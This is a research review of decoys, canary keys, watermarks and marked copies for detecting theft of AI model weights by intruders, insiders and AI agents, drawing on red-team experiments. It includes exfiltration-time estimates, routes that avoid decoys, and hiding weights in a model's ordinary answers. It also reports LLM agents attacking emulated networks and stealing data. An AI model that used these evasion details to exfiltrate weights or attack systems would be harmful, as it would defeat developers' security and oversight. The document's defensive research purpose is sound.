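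The 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would shorten the one-gigabit transfer to about 17 minutes and the ten-gigabit transfer to less than two. These times may be optimistic. When Brown and colleagues compressed a larger model about tenfold, its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. The thief would also have to compress the model on the developer's machines, where somebody might notice the extra work.

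Some thefts are too fast for any alert to stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each server would send 200 megabytes of the invented checkpoint, which takes less than two seconds at one gigabit per second.

Capping total outbound traffic at 100 megabits per second would slow the theft enough to give whoever answered the decoy's alert almost two days to stop it, provided the intruder couldn't copy the file to another account at the same cloud provider.

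### What decoy model servers attract

A decoy model server imitates a machine that runs a model. Many recent decoys imitate Ollama, a free program for running downloadable models, because it requires no login and careless owners leave it open to the internet.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four such decoys that ran for 84 days, until 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports a higher rate. Fourteen decoys that Lenhard's company launched in late October received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. In both cases, more than three quarters of the requests were basic enquiries, such as which models the server had. Only about 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's count asked a model to generate anything.

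Most visitors who went further wanted free computing or passwords and keys. Stevens (2026) often saw the question in his title, *How many states are there in the United States?*, in honeypot logs, and interprets it as a search for open models to use. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used decoy servers as free models for their own tools, two of which were autonomous programs for breaking into systems. In 90 days of decoy traffic, Wiz saw attackers steal a server's master key from memory and install software to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder on a decoy run by the security company Sekoia stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

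The best evidence about weights comes from Elzer and colleagues, because Ollama has separate commands for bringing a model in and sending one out. Visitors made 3,832 requests to bring models in and only 24 to send them out. All 24 contained web addresses or file paths instead of the name of a real model, which suggests the senders were probing for security holes.

But this is weak evidence about people who steal valuable weights. The decoys offered models such as Llama 3.1, which anyone can download for free, so nobody had a reason to steal them. Someone who wants a particular company's unreleased model would try to get into that company's network rather than scan the internet for open Ollama servers.

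Real servers attract similar visitors. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November, which found signs of strangers' access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers. Rapid7 checked each server's list of models, which includes any that strangers have added but doesn't record whether anyone has copied one out, so the scan couldn't measure theft.

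These decoys usually send prepared replies instead of running a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue in *InferD* that a real model would cost money to run, respond at varying speeds and give attackers something to manipulate. They accept that a question with a checkable answer exposes the decoy, but expect only a small minority of visitors to test for reasoning.

That looks too optimistic. About 60% of the requests to the main text-generation command in Elzer and colleagues' data were arithmetic questions. Visitors to Lenhard's decoys often asked how many of a farmer's sheep were left in the barn, changing the numbers each time to catch prepared answers. However, request counts exaggerate how many people are testing, since one client sent Lenhard's decoys the same sum 6,408 times. Elzer and colleagues found an easy partial solution by having some of their decoys recognise simple sums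 and calculate the answers.

An AI developer would learn more from a decoy server inside its own network than from one exposed to the internet. Lenhard's decoys each received about 1,100 requests a day, far too many to investigate. Internet scanners can't reach an internal server, so a single request for its list of models would deserve attention, unless it came from the company's own security scanner.

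### Thefts that touch no decoy

Several kinds of theft would set off none of these alarms:

- An intruder finds the exact path of the real checkpoint in a training script and copies only that file.
- An intruder takes over a training job that already loads the real weights.
- An intruder copies a whole disk or backup and never opens the decoy as a separate file.
- An attacker builds an imitation from the public model's answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that earlier decoys against this attack detect it only after it has succeeded, and proposes a way to divert the attacker earlier.
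- An attacker tampers with the hardware. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, demonstrated a malicious circuit that leaks weights from a wireless device. This matters for models on phones and similar equipment more than for those in data centres.

An intruder who controls an inference server can also avoid decoys by hiding the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

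days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × fraction that can carry hidden data)

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters and an attacker with 200,000 customer accounts, who can use a tenth of the output for hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes about 6,000 days. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size, which they call extreme, reduces this to 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days.

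Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence against this kind of leak. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens, and a computer can reproduce those numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation with the same seed and checks whether it gets the same tokens. Small differences occur naturally, but hiding a lot of data requires many unlikely choices. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check slowed the leak by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model on a busy service, they estimate that the check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

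### Watermarks identify a stolen copy later

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the developer recognise a stolen copy. It doesn't send an alert, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen copy.

Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit watermark in one layer of a model, long enough to record when and where that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one accelerator, and they could still read it in full after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. That was a mild test, since the thief in their compression experiment retrains on about 800 times as many tokens. They also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

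A developer could put a different watermark in each server's copy of the weights, then use it to identify which server to investigate if the weights appeared online. But the developer might never get a copy to check if a government ran the stolen model only on its own machines.

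## Can decoys expose insiders where most researchers have broad access?

Decoys are good at exposing someone who uses a colleague's account, because that person has to search through unfamiliar files. They are much less effective against an employee who steals from their own project, who knows which files are real and has permission to open them. Dividing access by project helps, because staff then have fewer innocent reasons to come across a decoy.

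### Three kinds of insider

An insider has a valid login, knows how the company names its training runs, and may have heard about the decoys. Much of what a thief does also looks like research. For example, a researcher whose training run keeps failing may well open another team's logs and checkpoints to see how that team avoided the problem.

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes masqueraders, who impersonate another user, from traitors, who use their own credentials. A company also has to deal with curious employees, who look at things without planning to take them.

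| Person | Knowledge of the files | What opening a decoy suggests | What to watch for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using a colleague's account | Usually poor | Probably an intruder, because the account's owner knows the file is a decoy | Attempts to use keys found in the files |
| A malicious employee | Good | Very little, if their job lets them read the folder | Copying the file out, or using what it contains |
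| A curious employee | Varies | Curiosity or a mistake | Usually nothing |

Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, explains why the first two cases need different decoys. A masquerader isn't authorised to use the account, so opening the decoy is enough evidence, even if its contents are unconvincing. An employee with legitimate access gives themselves away only by taking or using the information, which they won't do if they can see it's false.

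The hypothetical theft is a masquerade because the thief uses a stolen session, whether they are an outsider or a colleague. A colleague is harder to catch, though, because they may already know where the model checkpoints are.

### Experiments with people on someone else's account

Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys on real visitors by posting logins for vulnerable machines on web forums and in chat channels. The machines held genuine personal files with the names changed, and decoys with titles such as "stolen passwords". Twenty people logged in during the first week, and almost all opened decoys among their first few files. Only five triggered an alarm, four by using or changing false Gmail logins and one by trying false university credentials.

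An alarm triggered by opening the files would therefore have caught nearly everyone, including visitors who were only curious. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell curious visitors from criminal ones, so five out of 20 isn't a proper detection rate. They also acknowledge that they had no good way to test the system on traitors.

Ben Salem and Stolfo ran more tightly controlled experiments, published as *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). To measure false alarms, they asked 52 computer science students to plant decoys on their own computers and carry on as normal for about a week. To measure detection, they asked 40 other participants to act as thieves on a lab computer with more than 100,000 files.

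| Decoys per computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners | Touches by 10 simulated thieves | Average time before a thief touched one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

Every thief touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 27 of the 40 did so within two. If the true chance of a thief touching a decoy within ten minutes were only 90%, all 40 would do so about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). This is good evidence about how often decoys catch people who search a stranger's computer without knowing it contains them.

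This evidence is much weaker when applied to colleagues. The two thieves who took longest to catch had a definite idea of where to look. One wanted online banking details and ignored the documents folder, where most of the decoys were, and the other thought anything important would be in the administrator's files. A researcher who borrows a colleague's session to reach one particular checkpoint would be more like these two than the other 38.

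A decoy's location also mattered more than its subject. The thieves were looking for financial information, but they were more likely to open medical test results on the desktop than financial papers deep in folders. Nine of the 40 decoy locations attracted no thieves.

In another comparison, Ben Salem gave three groups of ten people a malicious, benign or neutral scenario to follow on a co-worker's computer. People given the malicious scenario touched nine decoys on average, while the others touched almost none. This suggests that employees who are merely curious would rarely trigger decoys, although participants following a script may be less inclined to wander than real employees.

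The false alarms are more worrying. The students accidentally touched 41 of the 1,300 decoys they had planted, or about one touch per decoy every 32 weeks, which is roughly 16 times the rate assumed in the earlier example of a company with 200 decoys. Some of the touches probably came from media players, which scan music folders for new files. Ben Salem concludes that accidental touches increase faster than the number of decoys, but one student accounted for nine of the 24 touches in the largest group, and without that student the increase is much closer to proportional.

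Decoys can also reduce false alarms from other detectors. Ben Salem modelled how each user normally searches their files. The model caught all the simulated thieves but wrongly flagged 1.12% of normal activity. Also checking whether users had touched decoys reduced this to 0.77%. In a later test with 160 users, the combined approach had a 95% chance of detecting an intrusion within 15 minutes, with at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use. At that rate, 500 researchers working 40-hour weeks could still set off up to 500 false alarms a week.

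### False records among the ones staff handle

Shabtai and colleagues studied people who misuse data that their job lets them see, which is closer to what a malicious employee would do. In *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016), they generated false records automatically and found that people had difficulty telling them from real ones. They also warned some participants that the database contained monitored honeytokens, and were surprised that the warning didn't change how people behaved.

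*Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), a blog post about the study, describes a game in which participants played bank loan officers who earned commission and could make more by breaking the rules. The system caught all but four of the 173 participants breaking them in some way. It caught practically everyone when 20% of the records were false, and did noticeably worse when 10% were false. Because nearly everyone cheated, the game can't show how often honest staff would set off an alarm.

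Simple probability explains much of the difference. If a dishonest employee misuses ten records at random, the chance that at least one is false is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) when a fifth of the records are false, and 65% when a tenth are.

Someone who steals weights needs only one file, so they don't face these odds. An employee who trained the model knows which file that is and might never touch a hundred decoy checkpoints beside it. The loan-officer result is more relevant to an employee who collects hundreds of research documents, since each document is another chance to pick up a false one.

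### Decoys by project

For RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists which attacks were feasible for each level of attacker. The specialists were more worried about people than about software. They rated human intelligence threats, such as getting employees to talk, and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible at all five levels. These ratings are expert opinion and don't measure how often such leaks happen, but they make sense for information that somebody can pass on in a short conversation.

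The report's main remedy is to divide information into compartments. At the second of its five security levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists, code names and monitoring of information moving between them. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted employee sees only one area.

Decoys are more informative when the company has told staff to stay within their own projects, because someone who opens a decoy in another project has then done something that needs explaining. Where every researcher can open every checkpoint and often does, opening a decoy checkpoint is almost no evidence of wrongdoing.

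A developer could set this up as follows:

1. Create one decoy folder in each sensitive project, with a believable checkpoint name and a false storage key.
2. Tell the project's lead and perhaps one other member, so that the team doesn't build on false results.
3. Record who opens the folder, but take no action over a single visit.
4. Ask for an explanation if someone from outside the project copies a file or returns several times.
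5. Treat any use of the false key as a break-in, and revoke the session.

The thresholds are a judgement based on the difference between looking at a file and taking it. They also protect curious staff from being investigated over one click. The scheme would still miss a project member who copies the real checkpoint. Two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic protect better against that.

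### Marked copies to trace a leak

Marked copies help a developer trace a leak after it happens. The developer gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document and compares the leaked text with its records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list deliberate misinformation of this kind, which they call "canary traps", among the measures for their fourth level. They put ordinary document watermarks at the third.

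Suppose a document has nine places where either of two wordings would do. This gives 2⁹, or 512, versions, enough to give each of 500 researchers a unique one. If a newspaper prints a passage that contains only three of those places, the developer can narrow the suspects to about 63 people.

Paraphrasing the document removes marks that depend on wording. A false fact, such as a different invented batch size in each copy, would survive, but a colleague might rely on it and waste a training run. It's safer to vary details that nobody will use, like the date of a planning meeting. Two recipients who compare their copies can still find the differences and remove them.

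A mark identifies only the copy that leaked, so if someone using a stolen session leaked a researcher's version, the researcher would get the blame. The developer should check the access logs before confronting anybody. Ben Salem's decoys carried a similar mark, a visible string tied to the computer's owner, which could show where a leaked screenshot came from.

### AI assistants that open decoys

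Many companies now give staff an AI assistant that can search internal documents. If a researcher asks it to summarise last year's failed training runs, the assistant might open a decoy. If it uses the researcher's login, the alert will be linked to the researcher, who never saw the file. Media players caused the same problem in Ben Salem's experiment by opening files in places their owners knew to avoid.

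The developer could hide decoys from the assistant, but then an insider could find them by comparing a folder's contents with what the assistant can see, or avoid them by having the assistant do the searching. It would be better to give the assistant its own identity in the logs and record whose request it was working on. The security team could then ignore a decoy that the assistant only scanned, and investigate one that it copied out at somebody's request.

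Decoys can also test the assistant's permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may reveal restricted material to people who aren't authorised to see it. A developer could put an invented code name in a decoy inside a restricted project, then ask the assistant about it from an account without access to that project. If the assistant recognises the name, it can leak the project's material to outsiders.

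### A theft and an accusation

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential documents about the chips and software in its AI data centres, but no model weights. US prosecutors said that from 2022 he pasted material into the notes app on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded hundreds of files to a personal cloud account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

An alarm on copying files might have missed him, because he copied the text inside them. A decoy design document from a neighbouring project that triggered an alert when opened would have had a better chance of catching him, particularly as he took so many files over a long period. But he worked on related software and had good reasons to read such documents, so one alert wouldn't have proved much, though it could have prompted someone to look at his uploads. Marked copies would have added little, since the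 files were in his own account.

A file decoy would not detect a hidden audio recorder like the one an OpenAI employee is charged with installing. The US Department of Justice announced the charge in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference*, staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room.

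The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence's statement that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't necessarily complete. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

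The complaint also alleges that the engineer used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. A false calendar entry might have helped detect such a search, but staff often look up rooms for ordinary reasons. Physically searching sensitive rooms is a much more direct defence against hidden microphones.

### What decoys do to trust

An employer that plants false files among colleagues' work is telling them it thinks one of them may be a thief. The decoys can also waste researchers' time, and someone who has been fooled once may start to doubt real documents. Researchers learn a lot by reading each other's work, but some may stop looking outside their own project even when they're allowed to.

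Supporters of decoys can reply that the alternatives are more intrusive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that monitors staff behaviour and spot checks on employees at their third level. At the fourth, they add rules on foreign travel and social media, and a requirement that staff report certain relationships. A decoy on a company server needs to log only the people who touch it, so most employees would never be recorded.

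This reply is right about decoys on a server, but not about every design. Ben Salem's software ran on the user's own computer and checked whether each file they opened was a decoy, which is close to general monitoring. Decoys also reduce surveillance of staff only if they replace some other monitoring. If the company adds them to its existing monitoring, employees face the suspicion without gaining any privacy.

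The developer can at least tell staff that decoys exist without saying where they are. Bowen and colleagues hoped that decoys would deter insiders, but in Shabtai and colleagues' experiment, warning people about decoys neither deterred them nor helped them avoid detection. Real employees have jobs to lose and may react more strongly than the participants, who were playing a game. Even so, the result suggests that telling staff would do little to reduce detection, and staff who hear about the decoys from their employer will probably resent them less than staff who find one by accident. Employment and privacy law may require some notice anyway.

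The choice of bait matters too. A file called "planned redundancies" would attract many honest people worried about their jobs, so the alerts would not be evidence of theft.

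## How well do decoys work against human attackers?

Decoys are good at detecting intruders who explore a network, and in experiments they also waste a lot of the intruders' effort. The evidence that they prevent data theft is much weaker, and nobody seems to have published a trial in which the target was model weights.

A decoy can have four different benefits. In the invented theft,

- detection means that the false key raises an alert,
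- delay means that the intruder reaches the checkpoint later than they otherwise would,
- prevention means that the checkpoint never leaves, and
- intelligence means that the developer learns something useful, such as which tools the intruder has.

One benefit doesn't guarantee another.

### Three attackers and four visits

Some of the best experiments come from a group of US government researchers and their partners. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how the group began with three red-teamers, professionals who test networks by attacking them with the owner's permission. The three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

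| Visit | What the team knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about decoys | 83% of their attacks on software flaws hit decoys, which made up 19% of the machines |
| 2 | The network had decoys | They avoided the most vulnerable-looking machines, but couldn't tell which were decoys |
| 3 | The network had decoys (this was false) | They spent a lot of time looking for decoys and confidently labelled some real machines as fake |
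| 4 | How the decoys worked, from the product's user guide | They avoided detection, but had to use slower and older methods |

This pilot had no control group, and the same three people learned from each visit. The researchers therefore designed a much larger experiment, the Tularosa study, and ran most of it in 2017.

### The Tularosa study

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 professional red-teamers. Each worked alone for a day on an identical simulated company network of 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. Half the participants also faced 50 decoy machines, which answered scans much as real ones did but could not be broken into. The instructions for about half of each group warned, "There may be deception on the network."

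EternalBlue, in the table below, is an attack on a flaw in Windows file sharing. The researchers had deliberately left the flaw unpatched on several machines.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning (35 people) | Warning only (28) | Decoys only (30) | Decoys and warning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful attacks reported, per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
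| People who took valuable files | 9 (26%) | 4 (14%) | 4 (13%) | 2 (7%) |
| Average time to first decoy alert | – | – | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 (73%) | 11 (37%) |

The results for detection are the strongest. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But a single packet sent to a decoy could raise an alert, so an ordinary network scan would trigger one. An intruder with a stolen cloud session may never need to scan a network. The simulated network also had no real users, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

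Decoys also clearly absorbed attackers' effort. Participants who faced them sent 25% less data to real machines, and 52% of their commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so random choice would have produced about the same share. The decoys probably worked mainly by doubling the number of targets. In the pilot, by contrast, decoys attracted far more than their share of attacks. A decoy checkpoint beside a real one would have a similar effect only if the intruder couldn't tell which to copy.

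The evidence on delay is less clear. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to pick their first real target with a common attack tool, compared with 129 minutes for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.072). Warned participants also reached their first decoy sooner. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues accept that the warning may have made the decoys less effective at delaying people, but think it more likely that participants were hunting for the deception.

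### Did anyone leave with less?

The measure closest to weight theft is how many people took valuable files. Thirteen of the 63 participants without decoys did so, compared with six of the 60 with decoys. The rate was about half as high with decoys, but the difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.055). The paper's discussion nevertheless calls the reduction significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the two proportions, runs from an 80% reduction to a 20% increase. An experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%.

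Some of the other statistics also need care. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many tests they ran. They give a p-value of 0.0034 for the finding that fewer people tried to use a stolen administrator account when they faced decoys and had been given a warning, but their test statistic implies about 0.03. In a later review, Ferguson-Walter says that decoys cut EternalBlue successes by 65%, but the published counts show a fall of 35% per person, which wasn't significant.

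Even so, most of the measures point the same way, and the decoys probably had some effect. But the study compared decoys with no extra defence, which favoured the decoys. Installing the patch for EternalBlue would have stopped that attack on every machine. The study doesn't show whether a security team should spend a week planting decoys or patching.

In another respect, the study probably understates the value of decoys, because it had no live defenders. The first alert came after 12 to 21 minutes on average. A defender who removed intruders within ten minutes of that alert, as the one-page plan for the invented theft requires, might have prevented many of the later thefts.

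### False answers to an intruder's commands

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) tested a more aggressive form of deception on 59 employees of a technology company. The software intercepted commands on the machines participants were attacking. It listed machines that didn't exist, ran tasks five minutes late, and corrupted the file participants were preparing to send out.

In the control group, which faced no deception, 63% of participants completed the theft. Significantly fewer did so when deception was used, roughly 30% judging from the published test statistics. Those who succeeded despite the deception took 106 minutes on average, after Shade and colleagues subtracted the five-minute delay, compared with 76 minutes in the control group. Another seven deceived participants sent out a file without finishing the task, and may have thought they had succeeded.

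This is better evidence of prevention than Tularosa, but the attackers were weaker. Nearly three quarters of the participants had no red-team experience, and the rules barred some commands that would have bypassed the deception. To protect a checkpoint this way, the storage service would have to change what it returns to a suspicious session. A mistake could corrupt a legitimate training run, a risk that a planted key doesn't carry.

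### ReSCIND and attackers' biases

IARPA, the research arm of the US Director of National Intelligence, launched the four-year ReSCIND programme in February 2024 (Washington Technology, *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology*, 2024). Its researchers are looking for ways to exploit attackers' cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement). IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* names Ferguson-Walter as programme manager, so the results aren't a fully independent check on her earlier work.

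The most detailed results come from Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. They gave 61 people two days to break into a simulated small business with 38 machines, 13 of them on the only workable route to the most valuable data. Groups of 19 and 22 people faced planted "triggers", and a control group of 20 did not. One trigger was a file of notes, apparently from an earlier attacker, containing credentials that offered a quick but risky way forward, while the alternative attack was slower but more reliable. Beltz and colleagues expected people to take the risk because they would see the slower attack as a loss of time.

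In the second round of triggers, participants aimed 50% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 68% in the control group. This is a large difference, nearly one standard deviation, though one sentence in the paper reverses its direction. The control group also got further into the network, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.0495). Most people in the experiment never got past the second of 12 stages, so its results provide little evidence about attackers skilled enough to reach the most valuable data.

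The triggers' effects on detection were mixed. Participants who faced them set off more alerts on one important machine. Three of the four triggers there were associated with more alerts, but the fourth, a password-protected decoy, was associated with fewer. False administrator accounts made no measurable difference to how participants used such accounts or how soon they gained higher privileges. Beltz and colleagues ran the control group in different months from the other groups, and several triggers overlapped, so it's hard to say which bias, if any, was responsible for the results.

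A design in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) avoids part of this problem. Each participant in a hacking contest attempts some challenges with a trigger and some without, in varying order, so differences in skill matter less. GrammaTech, which led one of the ReSCIND teams, cautions in *The cyberpsychology of hackers* that general psychological principles may not all apply in computer attacks. For now, AI developers can draw only the modest practical lesson that a false key may be more tempting if it looks quicker than the intruder's other options.

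### The British trials

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried deception products in real organisations and published its early findings in December 2025. The work involved 121 organisations, 14 commercial providers and 10 product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists five findings:

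1. Measures of outcomes are hard to produce, and need good data and context.
2. Providers use inconsistent terms, so buyers struggle to compare products.
3. Buyers lack impartial advice and real case studies.
4. Badly configured tools may miss threats, create false confidence or even let attackers into the network.
5. About 90% of organisations would rather not advertise that they use deception.

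The NCSC argues that deception slows attackers and makes them easier to detect. This is plausible, but none of its five findings includes a figure for either effect or for thefts prevented, and it doesn't appear to have published outcome figures since. The 90% figure shows that organisations prefer secrecy, but doesn't show that secrecy works better.

The warning about configuration is probably the most useful finding for a developer. A decoy server with a forgotten connection to the training cluster, for example, gives an intruder a new way in. The NCSC says the tools need constant tuning and regular updates, work that the one-day experiments didn't include.

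Companies that sell deception products have been less cautious. Horizon3.ai, a security company that worked with the NCSC on the programme, calls the trials "impartial, real-world validation" in *Beyond the Perimeter*. That is too strong, because the first lesson of the trials was that outcomes are hard to measure. Ferguson-Walter notes that there is little public evidence that individual products work, perhaps because a poor test result could harm sales.

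### Should a defender announce the decoys?

In Tularosa, participants who faced decoys and had a warning about them made the least progress on several measures. This seriously challenges the usual argument for keeping decoys secret, which is that people can't avoid a trap they don't know about. The NCSC also cites evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company runs honeypots.

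The evidence that deception lowers attackers' confidence is weaker than it appears. In Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues' *The Tularosa Study*, participants who were warned about deception reported more confusion and surprise. Self-doubt was correlated with low confidence in both warned groups, but this doesn't show that the warning lowered anyone's confidence. Among participants who had both decoys and a warning, those who suspected deception more strongly felt more confident. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports more confusion and self-doubt among red-teamers who believed deception was present, but people whose attacks were failing may have been quicker to suspect it.

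Warning attackers about decoys could also make some alarms less likely to go off. Half as many warned participants as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned participants had made less progress, but some may have become wary of logging in. Such wariness would be a particular problem for canary credentials.

Little evidence so far supports warning attackers about decoys that don't exist. The pilot team wasted time on nonexistent decoys, but in the Tularosa study a warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance. Some participants did blame imaginary traps, including one who complained of "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". The researchers suspect that the simulated network had too few of the oddities that people might mistake for deception.

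The amount of detail in a warning also matters. One vague sentence didn't help Tularosa's participants avoid decoys, but a user guide let the pilot team escape detection. A developer that announces its decoys should therefore keep secret which product it uses, where the decoys are and what the false keys look like.

A developer that relies on a few canary keys should probably not tell outsiders about them, because it needs the intruder to try one. A general warning about decoys is more useful to a developer that has them throughout its network, since it may make intruders doubt real systems too. Such a warning may help less than it did in the Tularosa study, where participants read it just before they started, because a real intruder might never see a statement on the company's website.

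### From a test network to a checkpoint

Real weight thieves would differ from the people in these experiments, mostly in ways that make decoys less effective. Tularosa's participants had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more. They also faced no punishment if caught. Both conditions encourage haste, which a state team with months to work could avoid. However, Tularosa's decoys were very simple, and better ones might have fooled people for longer.

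The participants also had the open-ended task of finding whatever seemed valuable, so they had reason to look at many machines. Someone who wants one particular checkpoint has less reason to explore. In the experiments on insiders, people who already knew where they wanted to look likewise took longest to catch.

None of the experiments directly tested how useful the resulting intelligence was. Real thefts provide better evidence. For example, thieves who stole AI prompts containing canary keys used the keys to list storage and search for more secrets.

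Researchers could directly test whether decoys help protect weights. They could give red-teamers a stolen session on a copy of a developer's cloud account, with a worthless 2-terabyte file in place of the checkpoint. One group would face decoys, and the other would face an account on which the defenders had spent the same number of hours removing keys and restricting access. Both would need live defenders, and the main result would be how often the red-teamers got the whole file out.

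## Do decoys still work when the attacker is an AI agent?

Decoys can still expose an AI agent, at least when a fake key sits where the agent has to look. Their effect on theft varies much more, ranging in experiments from no added protection to no successful attacks. It depends mainly on whether the agent comes across the decoys and whether it can still reach the real target afterwards.

### What an agent does differently

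The attacker here is a language model connected to a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Someone could give such an agent the stolen session from the invented theft, tell it to find the checkpoint, and leave it to work through the five steps.

An agent reads whatever its commands return, so it is less likely than a tired person to miss a false key on line 400 of a log. It may still decide not to use the key. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers with AI as working faster, across more systems and with fewer resources. This speed shortens steps 1 to 4 of the theft but not step 5, because an agent can't speed up the connection. A limit on outbound traffic therefore stays useful, but an alert may come too late if it has to wake somebody before the copying starts.

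Human red-teamers in the Tularosa study spent a day exploring their network, but an agent may take the first route that works. Its operator can also warn it about decoys in one sentence.

Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) reported an encouraging early result in *Perry*, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal data from an emulated company network. It succeeded in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them, where it aimed about 90% of its commands at decoys. But the model was a weak attacker even without decoys, so they had little to prevent. If decoys made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that both successes fell in the runs without them.

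### Decoys beside the path and on it

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small records service with a deliberate mistake, a debug page that revealed a working key, and placed decoys nearby, including a backup file containing a canary key. In both sessions with decoys, a model with 9.7 billion parameters read the real key and exported the records in six requests, over about a minute, without touching a decoy. Two sessions are too few to establish a rate, but they show why an agent that already has a working key may never look at the decoys.

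A larger experiment found the same problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, gave four models three attempts each at 15 web applications with real, published flaws. Without any defence, the models broke in at least once in 29 of the 60 combinations. Adding 13 fixed traps, such as misleading files and false accounts, left the total at 29. The logs suggest why:

- Six traps had nothing to do with what the agent was trying at the time.
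- Agents checked five others once or twice and gave up on them.
- The last two couldn't compete with an attack on the real application that was already working.

Ghifiardi then put the bait in the agent's path by making the debug page return a canary key instead of the real one. A 4-billion-parameter model used the canary key in 19 of 20 sessions. In the other session, it read the page but tried a key that the service didn't recognise.

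This strengthens the case for removing the researcher's real keys and leaving only the false one. Even then, the false key won't catch an agent that already knows its route to the checkpoint. Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers. In one network, a set of decoys delayed an attacker by 49% if it had no inside knowledge, but by only 2.5% if it knew the layout. An agent whose instructions include the checkpoint's exact location would have the same advantage.

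### What decoys add to removing the weakness

Most studies compare decoys with no defence. Ghifiardi also included runs with ordinary hardening, in which the defender removed the page that leaked the key.

| Debug page | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the service identified and blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
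| Returns a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

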